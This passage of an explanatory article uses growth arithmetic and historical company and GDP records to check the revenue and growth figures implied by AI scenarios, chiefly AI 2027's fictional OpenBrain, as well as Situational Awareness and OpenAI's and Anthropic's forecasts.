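# Economic Growth and Company Revenue Implied by AI Scenarios, Compared with Historical Records

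## What is being compared, and the arithmetic of growth

A dated AI narrative is a story about the future of artificial intelligence that ties its events to particular years or months. Writers use the form to work out how a technology forecast might play out in companies, governments and labour markets, and they include figures such as how many chips a company uses, how much electricity it draws and what it earns. Some of these figures amount to a rate of economic growth. Readers can compare that rate with the long records that economists and business historians have of how fast countries and companies have grown, to see whether any has ever grown that fast.

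The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025. It tells the month-by-month story of OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company that uses AI agents to speed up its own research. By March 2027 OpenBrain has a system that outperforms the best human programmers, and by December 2027 it has one that outperforms the best humans at every cognitive task. Chinese spies steal a model, a whistleblower goes to the *New York Times*, and the story splits into two endings. A small panel for 2026 gives OpenBrain's annual revenue alongside electricity use and computing costs. Readers can easily overlook the rate of growth that this revenue presupposes. A growth rate is implied when a scenario does not state it but it follows from what the scenario does state.

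*AI 2027* invites this kind of checking. It aims to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible", partly so that people could judge years later who was right. Eli Lifland, one of its five authors, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that it can be worth working through a specific hypothesis even if it is unlikely. Ten independent details, each 90% likely, all come true together only about 35% of the time. The details of an AI scenario depend on one another, which makes them more likely to come true together, but it also means that one wrong number can undermine much of the scenario, because revenue helps to pay for the chips that train the models, and the models drive the events.

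*AI 2027* bases its forecast through 2026 largely on extending straight trend lines. It treats later years as much less predictable, because from then on AI itself accelerates AI research. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the story, likewise calls the part containing the revenue projections "far more conditional" on rapid progress in AI capabilities. The 2027 figures are therefore conditional forecasts, which describe what follows if some premise comes true.

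### Output, value added and prices

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the money value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period, usually a quarter or a year. *Measuring GDP*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) explainer, gives the example of a baker. A loaf baked for a customer counts toward GDP, but if the baker makes the same loaf for family, only the ingredients count.

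Nominal GDP values this output at current prices. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes, so it rises only when the economy produces more. If nominal GDP rises by 5% while prices rise by 3%, real GDP has grown by about 1.9%, because 1.05/1.03 is about 1.019. National growth records usually concern real GDP, whereas companies report their sales in nominal money. The difference hardly matters for a firm that triples its sales in a year, but it does matter over a decade. At 3% inflation, prices rise by about a third in ten years, so a billion dollars in sales means a smaller firm at the end of the decade than at the start.

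A company's sales also overstate its contribution to GDP, which is its value added: sales minus what it buys from other producers and uses up. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American accounts, explains this with the example of a birthday cake. In a version with illustrative numbers, a farmer who buys nothing from other producers sells $8 of eggs and flour to a baker, who sells the finished cake for $30. The farmer's value added is $8 and the baker's is $22. GDP rises by $30, though total sales are $38, because the eggs and flour are counted in both the farmer's and the baker's sales.

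Like the baker, an AI company that rents computing power has to subtract an input from its sales to get its value added. The rent is part of the cloud provider's output, so $100 billion of AI revenue is not $100 billion of value added by the AI company. If the customers are businesses, they subtract their AI bills from their own sales in the same way. BEA also measures value added as employee compensation, plus taxes on production and imports less subsidies, plus gross operating surplus (roughly, profit before depreciation). This second method helps when a narrative includes wages and profits but not purchases.

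Comparisons between countries must also account for population and currency. An economy that grows by 5% while its population grows by 2% has grown by about 2.9% per person, so a record for total growth may not be a record for growth per person. Statisticians can convert GDP to dollars at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity, the rate at which money buys the same amount of goods and services in each country. According to the IMF, the two rates differ by a factor of between 2 and 4 for most emerging and developing countries. The choice of rate does not change a country's own real growth rate, but it changes how large the economy appears at the start.

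### Company revenue

Recognised revenue is what a company records as revenue for a past period under accounting rules. It is based on accrual accounting, which in the BEA glossary means recording the sale of a service when the seller provides it. A customer who pays $1,200 in January for a year's subscription therefore adds $100 to revenue each month.

Run-rate revenue expresses a company's recent pace of sales as an annual figure. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) explains that companies typically multiply the latest month's revenue by 12, so a firm with $10 million of sales in May has a run rate of $120 million, whatever it sold from January to April.

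Run rate and recognised revenue agree for a firm with steady sales, but run rate is higher for a fast-growing one, by a predictable amount. A firm that sells $1 million in January and 10% more each month roughly triples its monthly sales in a year. Its recognised revenue for the year is $21.4 million. Its December sales are $2.85 million, a run rate of $34.2 million, which is 60% more than its recognised revenue. Someone who compared that run rate with the previous year's recognised revenue would conclude that the firm had grown fivefold rather than threefold.

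Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how wide the gap gets in practice. It had revenue of $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to documents reported by Fortune (2026), which is $18.9 billion a year at that pace. In early April the company announced a run rate above $30 billion. The two figures are consistent because the run rate rose quickly during the quarter. Willison quotes the same announcement as putting it at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and the quarter's average pace of $18.9 billion lies between those two run rates.

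Even "run rate" has no single definition. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds a month of subscriptions multiplied by 12, according to a Reuters Breakingviews account quoted in a later post by Willison (2026). *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the prospectus for the company's planned share sale has the same definition, but its own analysis multiplies an estimate of third-quarter revenue by four. Fortune cautions that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, may calculate its run rate differently.

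The last distinction is between gross and net revenue on sales through a partner. If a customer buys $100 of AI use on a cloud platform and the platform keeps $20, the AI company's gross revenue is $100 and its net revenue, the share it keeps, is $80. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an article from the research organisation Epoch AI, Anthropic reports such sales gross and OpenAI reports them net, which raises Anthropic's reported revenue relative to OpenAI's.

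### Growth rates and doubling times

Something that grows by a fraction g each year multiplies its size by (1 + g) each year. After n years it has reached start × (1 + g)^n. Solving for g gives the annual growth rate between any two dates:

g = (end/start)^(1/years) − 1

A firm that goes from $2 billion to $16 billion in three years has a growth factor (the size at the end divided by the size at the start) of 8. The cube root of 8 is 2, so the firm doubled each year, which is annual growth of 100%. Dividing the total growth of 700% by three gives 233% a year, which is too high because a firm growing that fast would have reached $74 billion.

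The doubling time is the number of years T for which (1 + g)^T equals 2. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At 7% a year, for example, ln 2 is 0.693 and ln 1.07 is 0.0677, so the doubling time is 10.2 years.

| Growth a year | Doubling time | Growth factor over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.22 |
| 7% | 10.2 years | 1.97 |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 4.05 |
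| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

The common shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate to estimate doubling time works well in the first two rows but badly in the last, where it gives 0.7 years. Real GDP growth of 30% a year or more is called explosive growth. At 30% a year, an economy would be almost fourteen times as large after a decade.

Two mistakes are common with growth rates this high. The first is to confuse a percentage with a factor. Tripling is a factor of 3 but growth of 200%. Dean's revenue table correctly lists the rise from $1 billion in 2023 to $4 billion in 2024 as growth of 300%, but a reader who took that for tripling would put 2024 revenue at $3 billion. The press is also imprecise about this. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 both as having grown 1300%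 and as roughly 13.5 times the $1.2 billion of a year before. A factor of 13.5 is growth of 1,250%. The difference is a matter of rounding at a rate that high, but it would change the answer at a factor of 3.

The second mistake is to give a growth rate without its period. According to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third. That is growth of 47% over the quarter and more than 1,000% over the year. The two rates still differ when both are annualized. Four quarters of 47% growth would multiply revenue by about 4.6, but revenue actually multiplied by about 12 over the year because growth was faster in earlier quarters (144% in the second quarter). Annualizing one quarter's growth is a forecast, because it assumes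 the same rate will hold for a year.

### Starting size and duration

A growth rate is hard to interpret without the firm's starting revenue. A firm that triples from $1 million needs $2 million of new sales, which might come from one good contract. A firm that triples from $50 billion needs $100 billion of new sales within a year. Its customers must find that money in their budgets, and an AI company must also find the chips and electricity to serve them. Growth records fit this pattern. You and Bye write that it is extremely rare for a technology company with revenue above $1 billion to grow by more than 100% a year, while small firms often do.

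Duration matters just as much. An economy growing at 15% a year is 15% larger after one year and about four times as large after ten. A single very good year may not be progress, since an economy that shrinks by a fifth and then grows by 25% is back where it began. A scenario that requires ten years of fast growth should therefore be compared with records for growth over ten years, not one.

Size also limits how long rapid growth can last. You and Bye put AI revenue in August 2026 at around one-thousandth of the world economy. If it tripled every year, it would grow a thousandfold in ln 1,000 / ln 3, or about 6.3 years. They call this extrapolation very naive and do not offer it as a forecast, but it shows that within about six years either revenue growth will slow or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy.

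### From a story to a judgement

The comparison takes six steps. The first is to extract every figure for revenue, output or growth from the story, with its date, and work out any that are only implied. The second is to convert the figures to a common basis (real or nominal, revenue or value added, recognised or run-rate, gross or net) and express growth as a rate per year with a starting size and a duration. The third is to choose a reference class, the set of past cases with which to compare the new one, and find its historical maximum, the fastest growth on record for that kind of case, starting size and length of time. For countries, the choice depends heavily on whether to include catch-up growth, in which a poorer country adopts technology already in use elsewhere, or only frontier growth, in which a leading economy depends on new technology. The fourth is to compare the story with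 the record, preferably as a ratio of growth factors or doubling times, since "faster than ever" could describe either a slight excess or a hundredfold one. If the story exceeds the record, the fifth step is to look for a mechanism, by identifying what held growth back in the past cases and which event in the story removes that obstacle. The sixth is to judge how much the excess should lower confidence in the story, given how good the mechanism is and how closely the past cases resemble the one in the story.

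## Finding the company revenue a narrative implies

Some narratives chart a company's revenue, some give only a growth rate, and some mention only users or lost jobs. *AI 2027* gives revenue figures in several places, and they do not all agree, so it is a good case to work through in full.

### OpenBrain's revenue

The panel in the late-2026 chapter of AI 2027 lists OpenBrain's revenue as $35 billion, labelled "2026 annual". Dean's table in the compute forecast lists the company's yearly sales as $1 billion in 2023, $4 billion in 2024, $14 billion in 2025, $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027, so its 2026 figure is $10 billion higher than the panel's. A Manifold prediction market, *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, quotes the panel's figure as $45 billion. The panel may have changed after publication, though the wording of a market question is weak evidence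 of that.

The other figures in circulation are run rates. The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the story, gives annualized figures of $18 billion for the end of 2025 and $55 billion for 2026 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Dean gives a run rate of $50 billion for the end of 2026, in a passage on when the company starts to build its own data centres. The $100 billion for mid-2027 comes from *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* (2025) by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on parts of *AI 2027*. That figure is stated as annual recurring revenue (ARR), the subscription industry's term for a run rate. The chart beside the online story shows $191 billion a year in October 2027, which must be a run rate because it is a yearly amount given for a single month.

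| Figure | Date | Kind | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18 billion | end of 2025 | run rate | AI Futures Project |
| $35 billion | 2026 | a year's sales | AI 2027, panel |
| $45 billion | 2026 | a year's sales | Dean |
| $50 billion | end of 2026 | run rate | Dean |
| $55 billion | 2026 | run rate | AI Futures Project |
| $100 billion | mid-2027 | run rate | FutureSearch |
| $140 billion | 2027 | a year's sales | Dean |
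| $191 billion | October 2027 | run rate | chart beside the story |

The table mixes run rates with yearly sales, but it is possible to convert one into the other. If a company's run rate climbs at a steady percentage from R₀ at the start of a year to R₁ at the end, its sales for that year are:

sales = (R₁ − R₀) / ln(R₁/R₀)

With $18 billion at the start of 2026 and $55 billion at the end, this gives $37 billion divided by 1.117, or about $33 billion. That is close to the panel's $35 billion but far below Dean's $45 billion. Dean also puts OpenBrain's annual pace at the end of 2026 at only $50 billion. To sell $45 billion that year and end at that pace, OpenBrain would have had to start the year at about $40 billion, more than twice the $18 billion in the story.

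The same conversion works for the years on either side. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025) puts OpenAI's run rate at $6 billion in December 2024. If it rose from there to $18 billion, sales in 2025 were about $11 billion. If the run rate grows steadily from $55 billion to $191 billion by the end of October 2027, and keeps growing at the same rate through December, sales that year are about $127 billion. The table below compares this reconstruction with the published figures, with each year's growth factor in brackets.

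| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Average yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's table | $4bn | $14bn (3.5) | $45bn (3.2) | $140bn (3.1) | 3.3 |
| Same, with the panel's 2026 | $4bn | $14bn (3.5) | $35bn (2.5) | $140bn (4.0) | 3.3 |
| Rebuilt from run rates | $4bn | $11bn (2.7) | $33bn (3.0) | $127bn (3.8) | 3.2 |

The inconsistencies make little difference to the overall growth rate. In all three versions, OpenBrain's sales grow 32-fold to 35-fold in three years, slightly more than tripling each year and doubling about every seven months. The inconsistencies matter more for how the growth rate changes over time. Dean describes growth that slows gradually, while the run rates imply growth that speeds up in 2027. The story's events fit the run rates better, because OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheap model that outperforms the typical OpenBrain employee, in July 2027.

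They also affect whether OpenBrain can pay its bills. Both the panel and Dean's table put its computing costs at $40 billion in 2026. Sales of $45 billion would cover that, but with sales of $35 billion it would need $5 billion from investors for computing alone, before salaries.

### Why the path triples each year

Dean started from OpenAI's revenue in only 2023 and 2024, and expected growth to slow gradually from the rate between those years but remain exponential through 2027. Dean expected AI agents to sustain this growth by attracting customers willing to pay high prices for products such as "drop in remote workers". According to a footnote in the story, AI companies' revenues triple over 2025.

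Two yearly totals give only one growth rate, as readers complained soon after publication. The reply was that the record did cover only about two years but had more than one data point per year. FutureSearch's *Appendix* (2025) illustrates such a fit with a single exponential through a handful of reported OpenAI run rates, which gives growth of 9.4% a month, or 194% a year. The fit is loose in places. For May 2024, it gives $3.1 billion, compared with $3.4 billion in a press report.

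Extending that trend from $3.1 billion in May 2024 for 37 more months, at 9.4% a month, gives about $86 billion in June 2027. The trend alone therefore accounts for most of the $100 billion, without any assumption about what customers would be buying.

FutureSearch also examined how long earlier companies took to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue. That time has fallen by roughly 40% per decade, and OpenBrain's four years would beat ByteDance's record of six while staying on the trend. This second extrapolation is based on the winners of each era, so it describes how fast the fastest company might grow but does not show whether OpenAI will be that company.

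What FutureSearch added to the trend lines was an account of where the money might come from. It split OpenAI's revenue by type of customer and projected each part to June 2027:

| Source of revenue | Early 2025 | June 2027 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | $3.8bn | $14.5bn | 3.8 |
| Businesses | $2.3bn | $17.4bn | 7.6 |
| Agents | $0.5bn | $62.6bn | 125 |
| Total | $6.6bn | $94.5bn | 14.3 |

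The accompanying text gives a total of $99 billion, which the headline rounds to $100 billion. The difference may be sales through the API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. FutureSearch discusses the API but leaves it out of the table because it decided the API would not drive growth.

Agents supply about two thirds of the total and are almost the only reason the growth is extraordinary. Without them, revenue goes from $6.1 billion to $31.9 billion in about two and a quarter years, a little more than doubling each year. Agent revenue has to grow more than eightfold each year. FutureSearch divides it among personal assistants, customer service representatives, knowledge workers such as analysts, software engineers, and researchers, and argues that an agent able to replace a full-time worker can be sold for a large fraction of that worker's salary. It concludes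 that OpenAI could reach $100 billion by mid-2027 only with a huge new business in agents.

This breakdown is hard to reconcile with the plot. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself. Until July 2027, its customers have only Agent-1, compared in the story to a scatterbrained employee who needs careful management, and the cheaper Agent-1-mini. These products seem too limited to earn $62.6 billion a year by June, largely by replacing workers. The $191 billion in October is easier to explain, since Agent-3-mini has been on sale for three months by then.

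Dean's chip figures provide another check on the revenue path. The leading company serves its customers with the equivalent of 75,000 H100s (Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2024) in 2024 and 2 million in 2027, a 27-fold increase. Revenue in the table rises 35-fold, so annual sales per chip rise from about $53,000 to $70,000, a modest increase for models that are supposed to be vastly more capable. On the supply side, the growth in chips is the only unusual thing the path requires.

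### The dispute over OpenAI's own forecast

The LessWrong essay *Comments on "AI 2027"* called the $140 billion implausible because it far exceeded OpenAI's own forecast, which at the time passed $125 billion only in 2029. OpenAI was planning to grow about 34-fold in five years, roughly doubling each year, while OpenBrain grows slightly more than that in three. Companies raising money rarely understate their prospects to investors, so a scenario that runs two years ahead of the company's own forecast deserves some suspicion.

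The essay also criticized FutureSearch's inputs. FutureSearch estimated that ChatGPT had 27 million paying subscribers in April 2025, but the actual number was 20 million. FutureSearch also appeared to assume that OpenAI would have a near-monopoly on agents, although OpenAI had no large technical lead and business customers do not choose software the way consumers do. Finally, the essay expressed doubt that developers could yet make agents trustworthy enough to act independently at the scale these sales would require.

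A member of the *AI 2027* team replied in the comments with two main points. The first was that OpenBrain stands for whichever company leads, so its revenue is roughly the highest among OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google's AI business, and a forecast for OpenAI alone is the wrong comparison. Dean's forecast includes a similar note that only AI revenue counts if the leader is a giant such as Google or Meta.

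This is a fair statistical point. If three companies each had an independent 10% chance of reaching some level of sales, the chance that at least one would reach it is 27%. In practice the chances are not independent, since the companies compete for the same customers and a boom or slump in AI would affect them all. The point also complicates comparisons with history. If different companies lead in 2024 and 2027, dividing the leading revenue in 2027 by that in 2024 does not give the growth of any one company. The new leader had less revenue than the old one in 2024, so it must have grown faster than that ratio. FutureSearch, however, wrote explicitly about OpenAI.

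The team member also replied that the figure is a conditional forecast. *AI 2027* sets its key events in the year its lead authors considered most likely, which is earlier than their median. Given agents as capable as the story's, the team member thought $140 billion might be conservative, and pointed to Microsoft's office software division as an existing business of roughly the right size. If the critic only meant that $140 billion was a poor unconditional median forecast, the two sides agreed.

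The critic also expected sales to grow more slowly than FutureSearch projected, even if AI became as capable as the story describes. Large business contracts often take longer to close than the three to nine months by which OpenBrain leads its rivals, so competitors could catch up before the customer has signed. The people who buy business software often don't use it themselves, and they have reasons to prefer a familiar supplier to the best product. FutureSearch's comparisons with Google, Facebook and TikTok would not account for these obstacles, since all three are free to their users. The critic thought the subscriber error mattered more than its size suggested, because consumer growth was the only part of the projection that anyone could yet check.

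The disagreement is about how quickly capability becomes revenue, and OpenAI's internal forecast has little bearing on it. FutureSearch also published an unconditional forecast, which helps to separate the two readings. In May 2025 it put OpenAI's run rate in mid-2027 at $39 billion, with an 80% interval from $11 billion to $70 billion. Agents contributed only $3.7 billion to the central case. Since the interval leaves 10% above its upper end, FutureSearch gave OpenAI less than a one-in-ten chance of reaching $100 billion, although it had just drawn up a plan for how OpenAI could do so. The two are consistent because the plan shows how the money could arrive if agents work, while the forecast includes FutureSearch's doubt that they would.

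Expectations then moved fairly quickly towards the story. In internal documents from 2024, OpenAI expected to reach $100 billion in annual revenue in 2029, according to The Daily Upside. In a podcast interview covered by Ma (2025) for Fortune, the investor Brad Gerstner asked how a company with $13 billion of revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered that revenue was well above $13 billion and suggested it could reach $100 billion in 2027. At about the same time, forecasters on Metaculus (2025) gave a 54% chance that at least one of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have that much revenue in 2027. By late 2026, the growth rates in a newer FutureSearch forecast implied an OpenAI run rate of roughly $90 billion to $105 billion in mid-2027.

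The conditional defence has a weakness, however. If revenue depends on capabilities, revenue that arrives on time should be a sign that the capabilities did too. But when AI Futures Project graded the story's predictions for 2025, revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, while the quantitative measures as a whole had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At least in that first year, revenue kept up with the story's predictions without all the progress the story described.

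The essay separately argued that $140 billion might not be enough. It estimated that serving customers costs an AI company about 75% of revenue, and OpenAI owed Microsoft another 20%. That would leave $7 billion of the $140 billion for everything else, while the essay projected that one company would spend $70 billion on research in 2027. FutureSearch had concluded that $100 billion a year would pay for the computing in the story. Much depends on the cost of serving customers, which another commenter argued was too uncertain to fix at 75%, since a company can halve it with a better training recipe or a smaller model. But a revenue figure alone is not enough to tell whether a company can afford what it does in a narrative.

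### Situational Awareness, Amodei and OpenAI's plan for 2030

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the chapter on the trillion-dollar cluster, he asks when a big technology company will reach a revenue run rate of $100 billion from AI, as part of his argument that revenue could justify enormous data centres. His estimate rests on even less evidence than Dean's. OpenAI's run rate had risen from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024, so he took revenue to be doubling every six months, a growth factor of 4 a year. He assumed a run rate of $10 billion by early 2025 and projected $100 billion in mid-2026.

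Aschenbrenner's arithmetic is a little generous. Going from $2 billion to $100 billion takes 5.6 doublings, or 34 months, which leads to December 2026, half a year later than he projected. The difference matters because revenue doubles every six months at that growth rate. Aschenbrenner called the extrapolation naive and supported it with a different calculation. Microsoft Office had about 350 million paid subscribers, and if a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, that would bring in $140 billion a year.

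Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a growth rate instead of a target. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the company's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. These figures are annualized revenue at the end of each year. Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to Anthropic's and OpenAI's annualized revenue from when each passed $1 billion. It also found that Anthropic's revenue grew by a factor of 10 a year, with a 90% interval of 8 to 12, while OpenAI's grew by a factor of 3.4.

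Tenfold annual growth is well supported as a description of the past, but the size of the world economy would soon limit it, since a run rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025 would become $90 trillion at the end of 2029. Amodei said that the curve could not continue forever. Small differences in the growth rate also matter over just two years. Growing by a factor of 8 each year leads to about $580 billion at the end of 2027, while a factor of 12 leads to $1.3 trillion. A narrative of "tenfold a year" growth therefore implies a specific revenue figure only if it includes the date on which that growth stops.

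OpenAI's projection is the most modest of the three. CNBC reported in February 2026 that the company had told investors to expect more than $280 billion of full-year revenue in 2030, with consumers and businesses contributing about equally. Starting from about $13 billion in 2025, revenue would have to multiply by 21.5 in five years, growing about 85% a year. At the pace in Dean's table, OpenBrain would pass $280 billion in 2028. OpenAI's plan is demanding because revenue would have to nearly double every year for five years, the last of them at a size that few companies ever reach.

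### When the story states no figure

The simplest way to derive revenue that a narrative leaves out is to multiply the number of paying users by the price, as in Aschenbrenner's Office example. But stories tend to mention only users, most of whom do not pay. In *AI 2027*, 10% of Americans, or about 34 million people, consider an AI "a close friend" by July 2027. If all of them pay $20 a month, annual revenue is $8.2 billion. If they all pay $200 a month, the price of OpenAI's top subscription when the story came out, it is $82 billion. But ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in March 2025 and 20 million paying subscribers in April, so only about 4% paid. With that share and the $20 price, annual revenue is $0.3 billion, about 1/250 of the highest estimate.

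For stories about automation, the usual method is to multiply the number of workers replaced by their wages. *AI 2027* has a sum of this form in a footnote, though for people whom OpenBrain hires: the equivalent of 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour for 2,000 hours a year cost $4 billion. Suppose a narrative has AI replace a million such workers, each costing $200,000 a year. Their wages come to $200 billion, but that is what employers stop paying, and the AI company receives only what it charges. So the sum needs two more terms:

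revenue = workers replaced × yearly wage × price as a share of the wage × company's share of the market

FutureSearch collected the prices OpenAI was reportedly considering in early 2025: $2,000 a month for a basic agent, $10,000 for one that develops software and $20,000 for one that does PhD-level research. A year of the basic agent would cost 12% of a $200,000 annual wage, and a year of the software agent would cost 60%. At these prices, a leading company with 30% to 80% of the market would have revenue of between $7 billion and $96 billion.

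Competition could push it lower still. According to a footnote in the story, the price of a given AI capability falls about 50-fold a year. If that continued, replacing a worker would soon cost almost nothing, and customers would keep nearly all of the savings. A narrative can therefore consistently describe both mass unemployment and modest AI revenue, and treating lost wages as AI revenue will overstate that revenue.

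Multiplying all the low guesses together, and then all the high ones, exaggerates the range, because the guesses are unlikely to all err in the same direction. If three inputs are each uncertain by a factor of 3 either way, this method puts the extremes a factor of 27 from the central estimate, which is a 729-fold range from bottom to top. If the errors are independent, however, the combined error on a logarithmic scale is the square root of the sum of their squares. The result is then uncertain by a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7, either way, and the range is about 45-fold. The errors in an AI scenario may well not be independent. A higher price means fewer buyers, which narrows the range, but a more capable agent sells at a higher price to more people, which widens it.

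Working backwards from revenue to the number of customers is often more informative. FutureSearch's $62.6 billion of agent revenue would take 26 million subscribers at $200 a month, 2.6 million agents at $2,000 a month or 260,000 at $20,000. Readers can judge whether the narrative has close to that many subscribers or agents by that date more easily than they can judge a total in billions.

A revenue figure derived from a story is unlikely to be more precise than FutureSearch's forecast of May 2025, which used reported subscriber numbers and prices for a real company and looked only two years ahead. Its 80% interval still spanned a factor of more than 6. From the $8 billion run rate that FutureSearch estimated for March 2025, the lower end requires growth of about 15% a year, which is unremarkable for a large company, and the upper end requires about 160%, which is very rare. A range derived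 from a story is likely to be at least as wide, so the growth it implies can be called unprecedented only if the low end of the range exceeds the historical maximum.

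## The fastest revenue growth of companies before the AI boom

To identify the fastest-growing companies on record, analysts have timed how long companies took to grow from one round revenue figure to another. They have also counted how often companies of a given size grew at a given rate, which shows how unusual the record holders were.

### From $10 billion to $100 billion

In October 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for US companies that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual sales within ten years. Burnham found only seven in the previous fifty years, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws*. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years each, while Google took ten. Tenfold growth averages 39% a year over seven years and 26% a year over ten. OpenAI was reportedly planning to grow by the same amount in about three years, which would require average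 growth of 115% a year.

Many companies that quickly reach $10 billion in revenue don't grow beyond a few times that amount. Neither the vaccine maker Moderna nor the gas exporter Cheniere Energy had passed $40 billion. Moderna was growing far faster than Tesla or Meta when it passed $10 billion, so a company's growth up to that point is a poor guide to its later growth.

The seven-year record also depends on rounding Tesla's revenue up or adjusting it for inflation. Tesla's highest annual revenue before the study was $97.7 billion, in 2024, which is just short of $100 billion.

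### From $1 billion to $100 billion

FutureSearch used five past companies to estimate that the time taken to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue falls by 40% per decade. For each company, the table adds the average growth rate this time implies and the longest the company could have taken and still reached $100 billion by 2025, when FutureSearch compiled its list.

| Company | Passed $1 billion | Years to $100 billion | Average growth a year | Longest time possible |
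|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1990 | 28 | 18% | 35 years |
| Amazon | 1997 | 18 | 29% | 28 years |
| Google | 2003 | 14 | 39% | 22 years |
| Facebook | 2009 | 11 | 52% | 16 years |
| ByteDance | 2017 | 6 | 115% | 8 years |

The list has small errors. Facebook's end date is 2021, which is 12 years after 2009, and Amazon sold only $148 million of goods in 1997 and first passed $1 billion in 1999. Correcting these errors barely changes the trend, since a line fitted through the five points falls by about 42% a decade either way.

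The last column shows a bigger problem. A company that passed $1 billion in 2017 could be on the list only if it needed eight years or less, whereas one that did so in 1990 had 35 years. This limit also falls by about 42% a decade. Even if companies had never become faster, a list compiled this way could show much the same trend, because it would leave out the slow recent companies that have not finished yet.

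At least one company from earlier decades, Walmart, also grew fast. Its annual revenue passed $1 billion in the year to January 1980 and $100 billion in the year to January 1997, which took 17 years. Microsoft passed $1 billion ten years later than Walmart and took 28 years to reach $100 billion. The limit does not exclude fast companies from earlier decades, so finding none would have been evidence of acceleration. From Walmart to ByteDance, the record time for growing from $1 billion to $100 billion has fallen by about 25% a decade, partly because of inflation, since a billion dollars bought about three times as much in 1980 as in 2017.

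For a company that passed $1 billion in 2023, as OpenAI did, the slower trend suggests a record of about five years and the faster one about four and a half. The correction therefore makes little difference for the next record holder, but it matters more when extending the trend over several decades or treating it as a law about companies in general.

### How often companies of a given size grow fast

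*The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016) reports base rates of sales growth, meaning the share of past cases in which sales grew at a given rate. It covers the world's 1,000 largest listed companies by market value from 1950 to 2015. It converts all sales to 2015 dollars and calculates each company's average annual growth over one, three, five and ten years from each starting year. It then sorts these cases into ten groups by starting sales, with an extra group for companies above $50 billion, and gives the share of each group in each band of growth rates.

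Their highest band is growth of more than 45% a year, after inflation. These are the shares for some of the groups:

| Starting sales | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under $325 million | 15.1% | 11.3% | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| $700 million to $1.25 billion | 6.1% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| $4.5 billion to $7 billion | 3.8% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| $12 billion to $25 billion | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
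| over $50 billion | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Growth of 45% a year for three years triples a company's sales. About 1% of companies with a few billion dollars of sales grew that fast, and practically none with more than $50 billion did. OpenBrain, which starts from $4 billion in 2024, more than triples its sales every year.

The 0.1% entry in the table cannot be right. A company that began with $12 billion in revenue and grew by 45% a year for ten years would end with more than $490 billion, and no company had done that. The entry probably reflects an error in the underlying data. Such errors are easy to miss in the middle of a distribution, but at the extremes, where there are only a handful of cases, they can produce a false record.

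In February 2015, Elon Musk said he hoped Tesla would grow by 50% a year for a decade, from estimated sales of $6 billion. That would have brought its sales to about $346 billion in 2025. Mauboussin and colleagues found that no company of that initial size had grown by 45% a year for ten years, and only 0.2% had grown by 30% to 35%. Tesla's sales reached about $95 billion in 2025, which was still some of the fastest growth of any large American company.

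Mauboussin and Callahan (2021) acknowledged in *The Impact of Intangibles on Base Rates* that the table was a worse guide to Amazon's growth. In 2017 an analyst expected Amazon's sales to grow by 16% a year, from $136 billion in 2016 to $517 billion in 2025. No company with over $100 billion of sales had ever grown that fast for that long. Amazon's sales grew by an average of 25% a year and reached $514 billion in 2022, about three years ahead of the forecast.

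They attribute such growth partly to the rise of intangible assets such as software, which cost a lot to develop but little to copy. In their data for 1984 to 2020, median sales growth over five years was 10.4% a year for healthcare companies, 7.9% for technology and 5.0% for manufacturing. Growth rates also varied more among healthcare and technology companies than among manufacturers, so intangible assets seem to make both big failures and big successes more common.

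The evidence is weaker for large companies. Among those with $5 billion to $10 billion of sales, median five-year growth was 3.9% for both technology and manufacturing. Above $100 billion, there are only 49 five-year cases in technology. The argument also applies imperfectly to AI companies. A model is cheap to copy, but each additional customer needs computing power, so serving ten times as many customers costs far more than selling ten times as many copies of an office program.

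### OpenAI's forecast against the base rates

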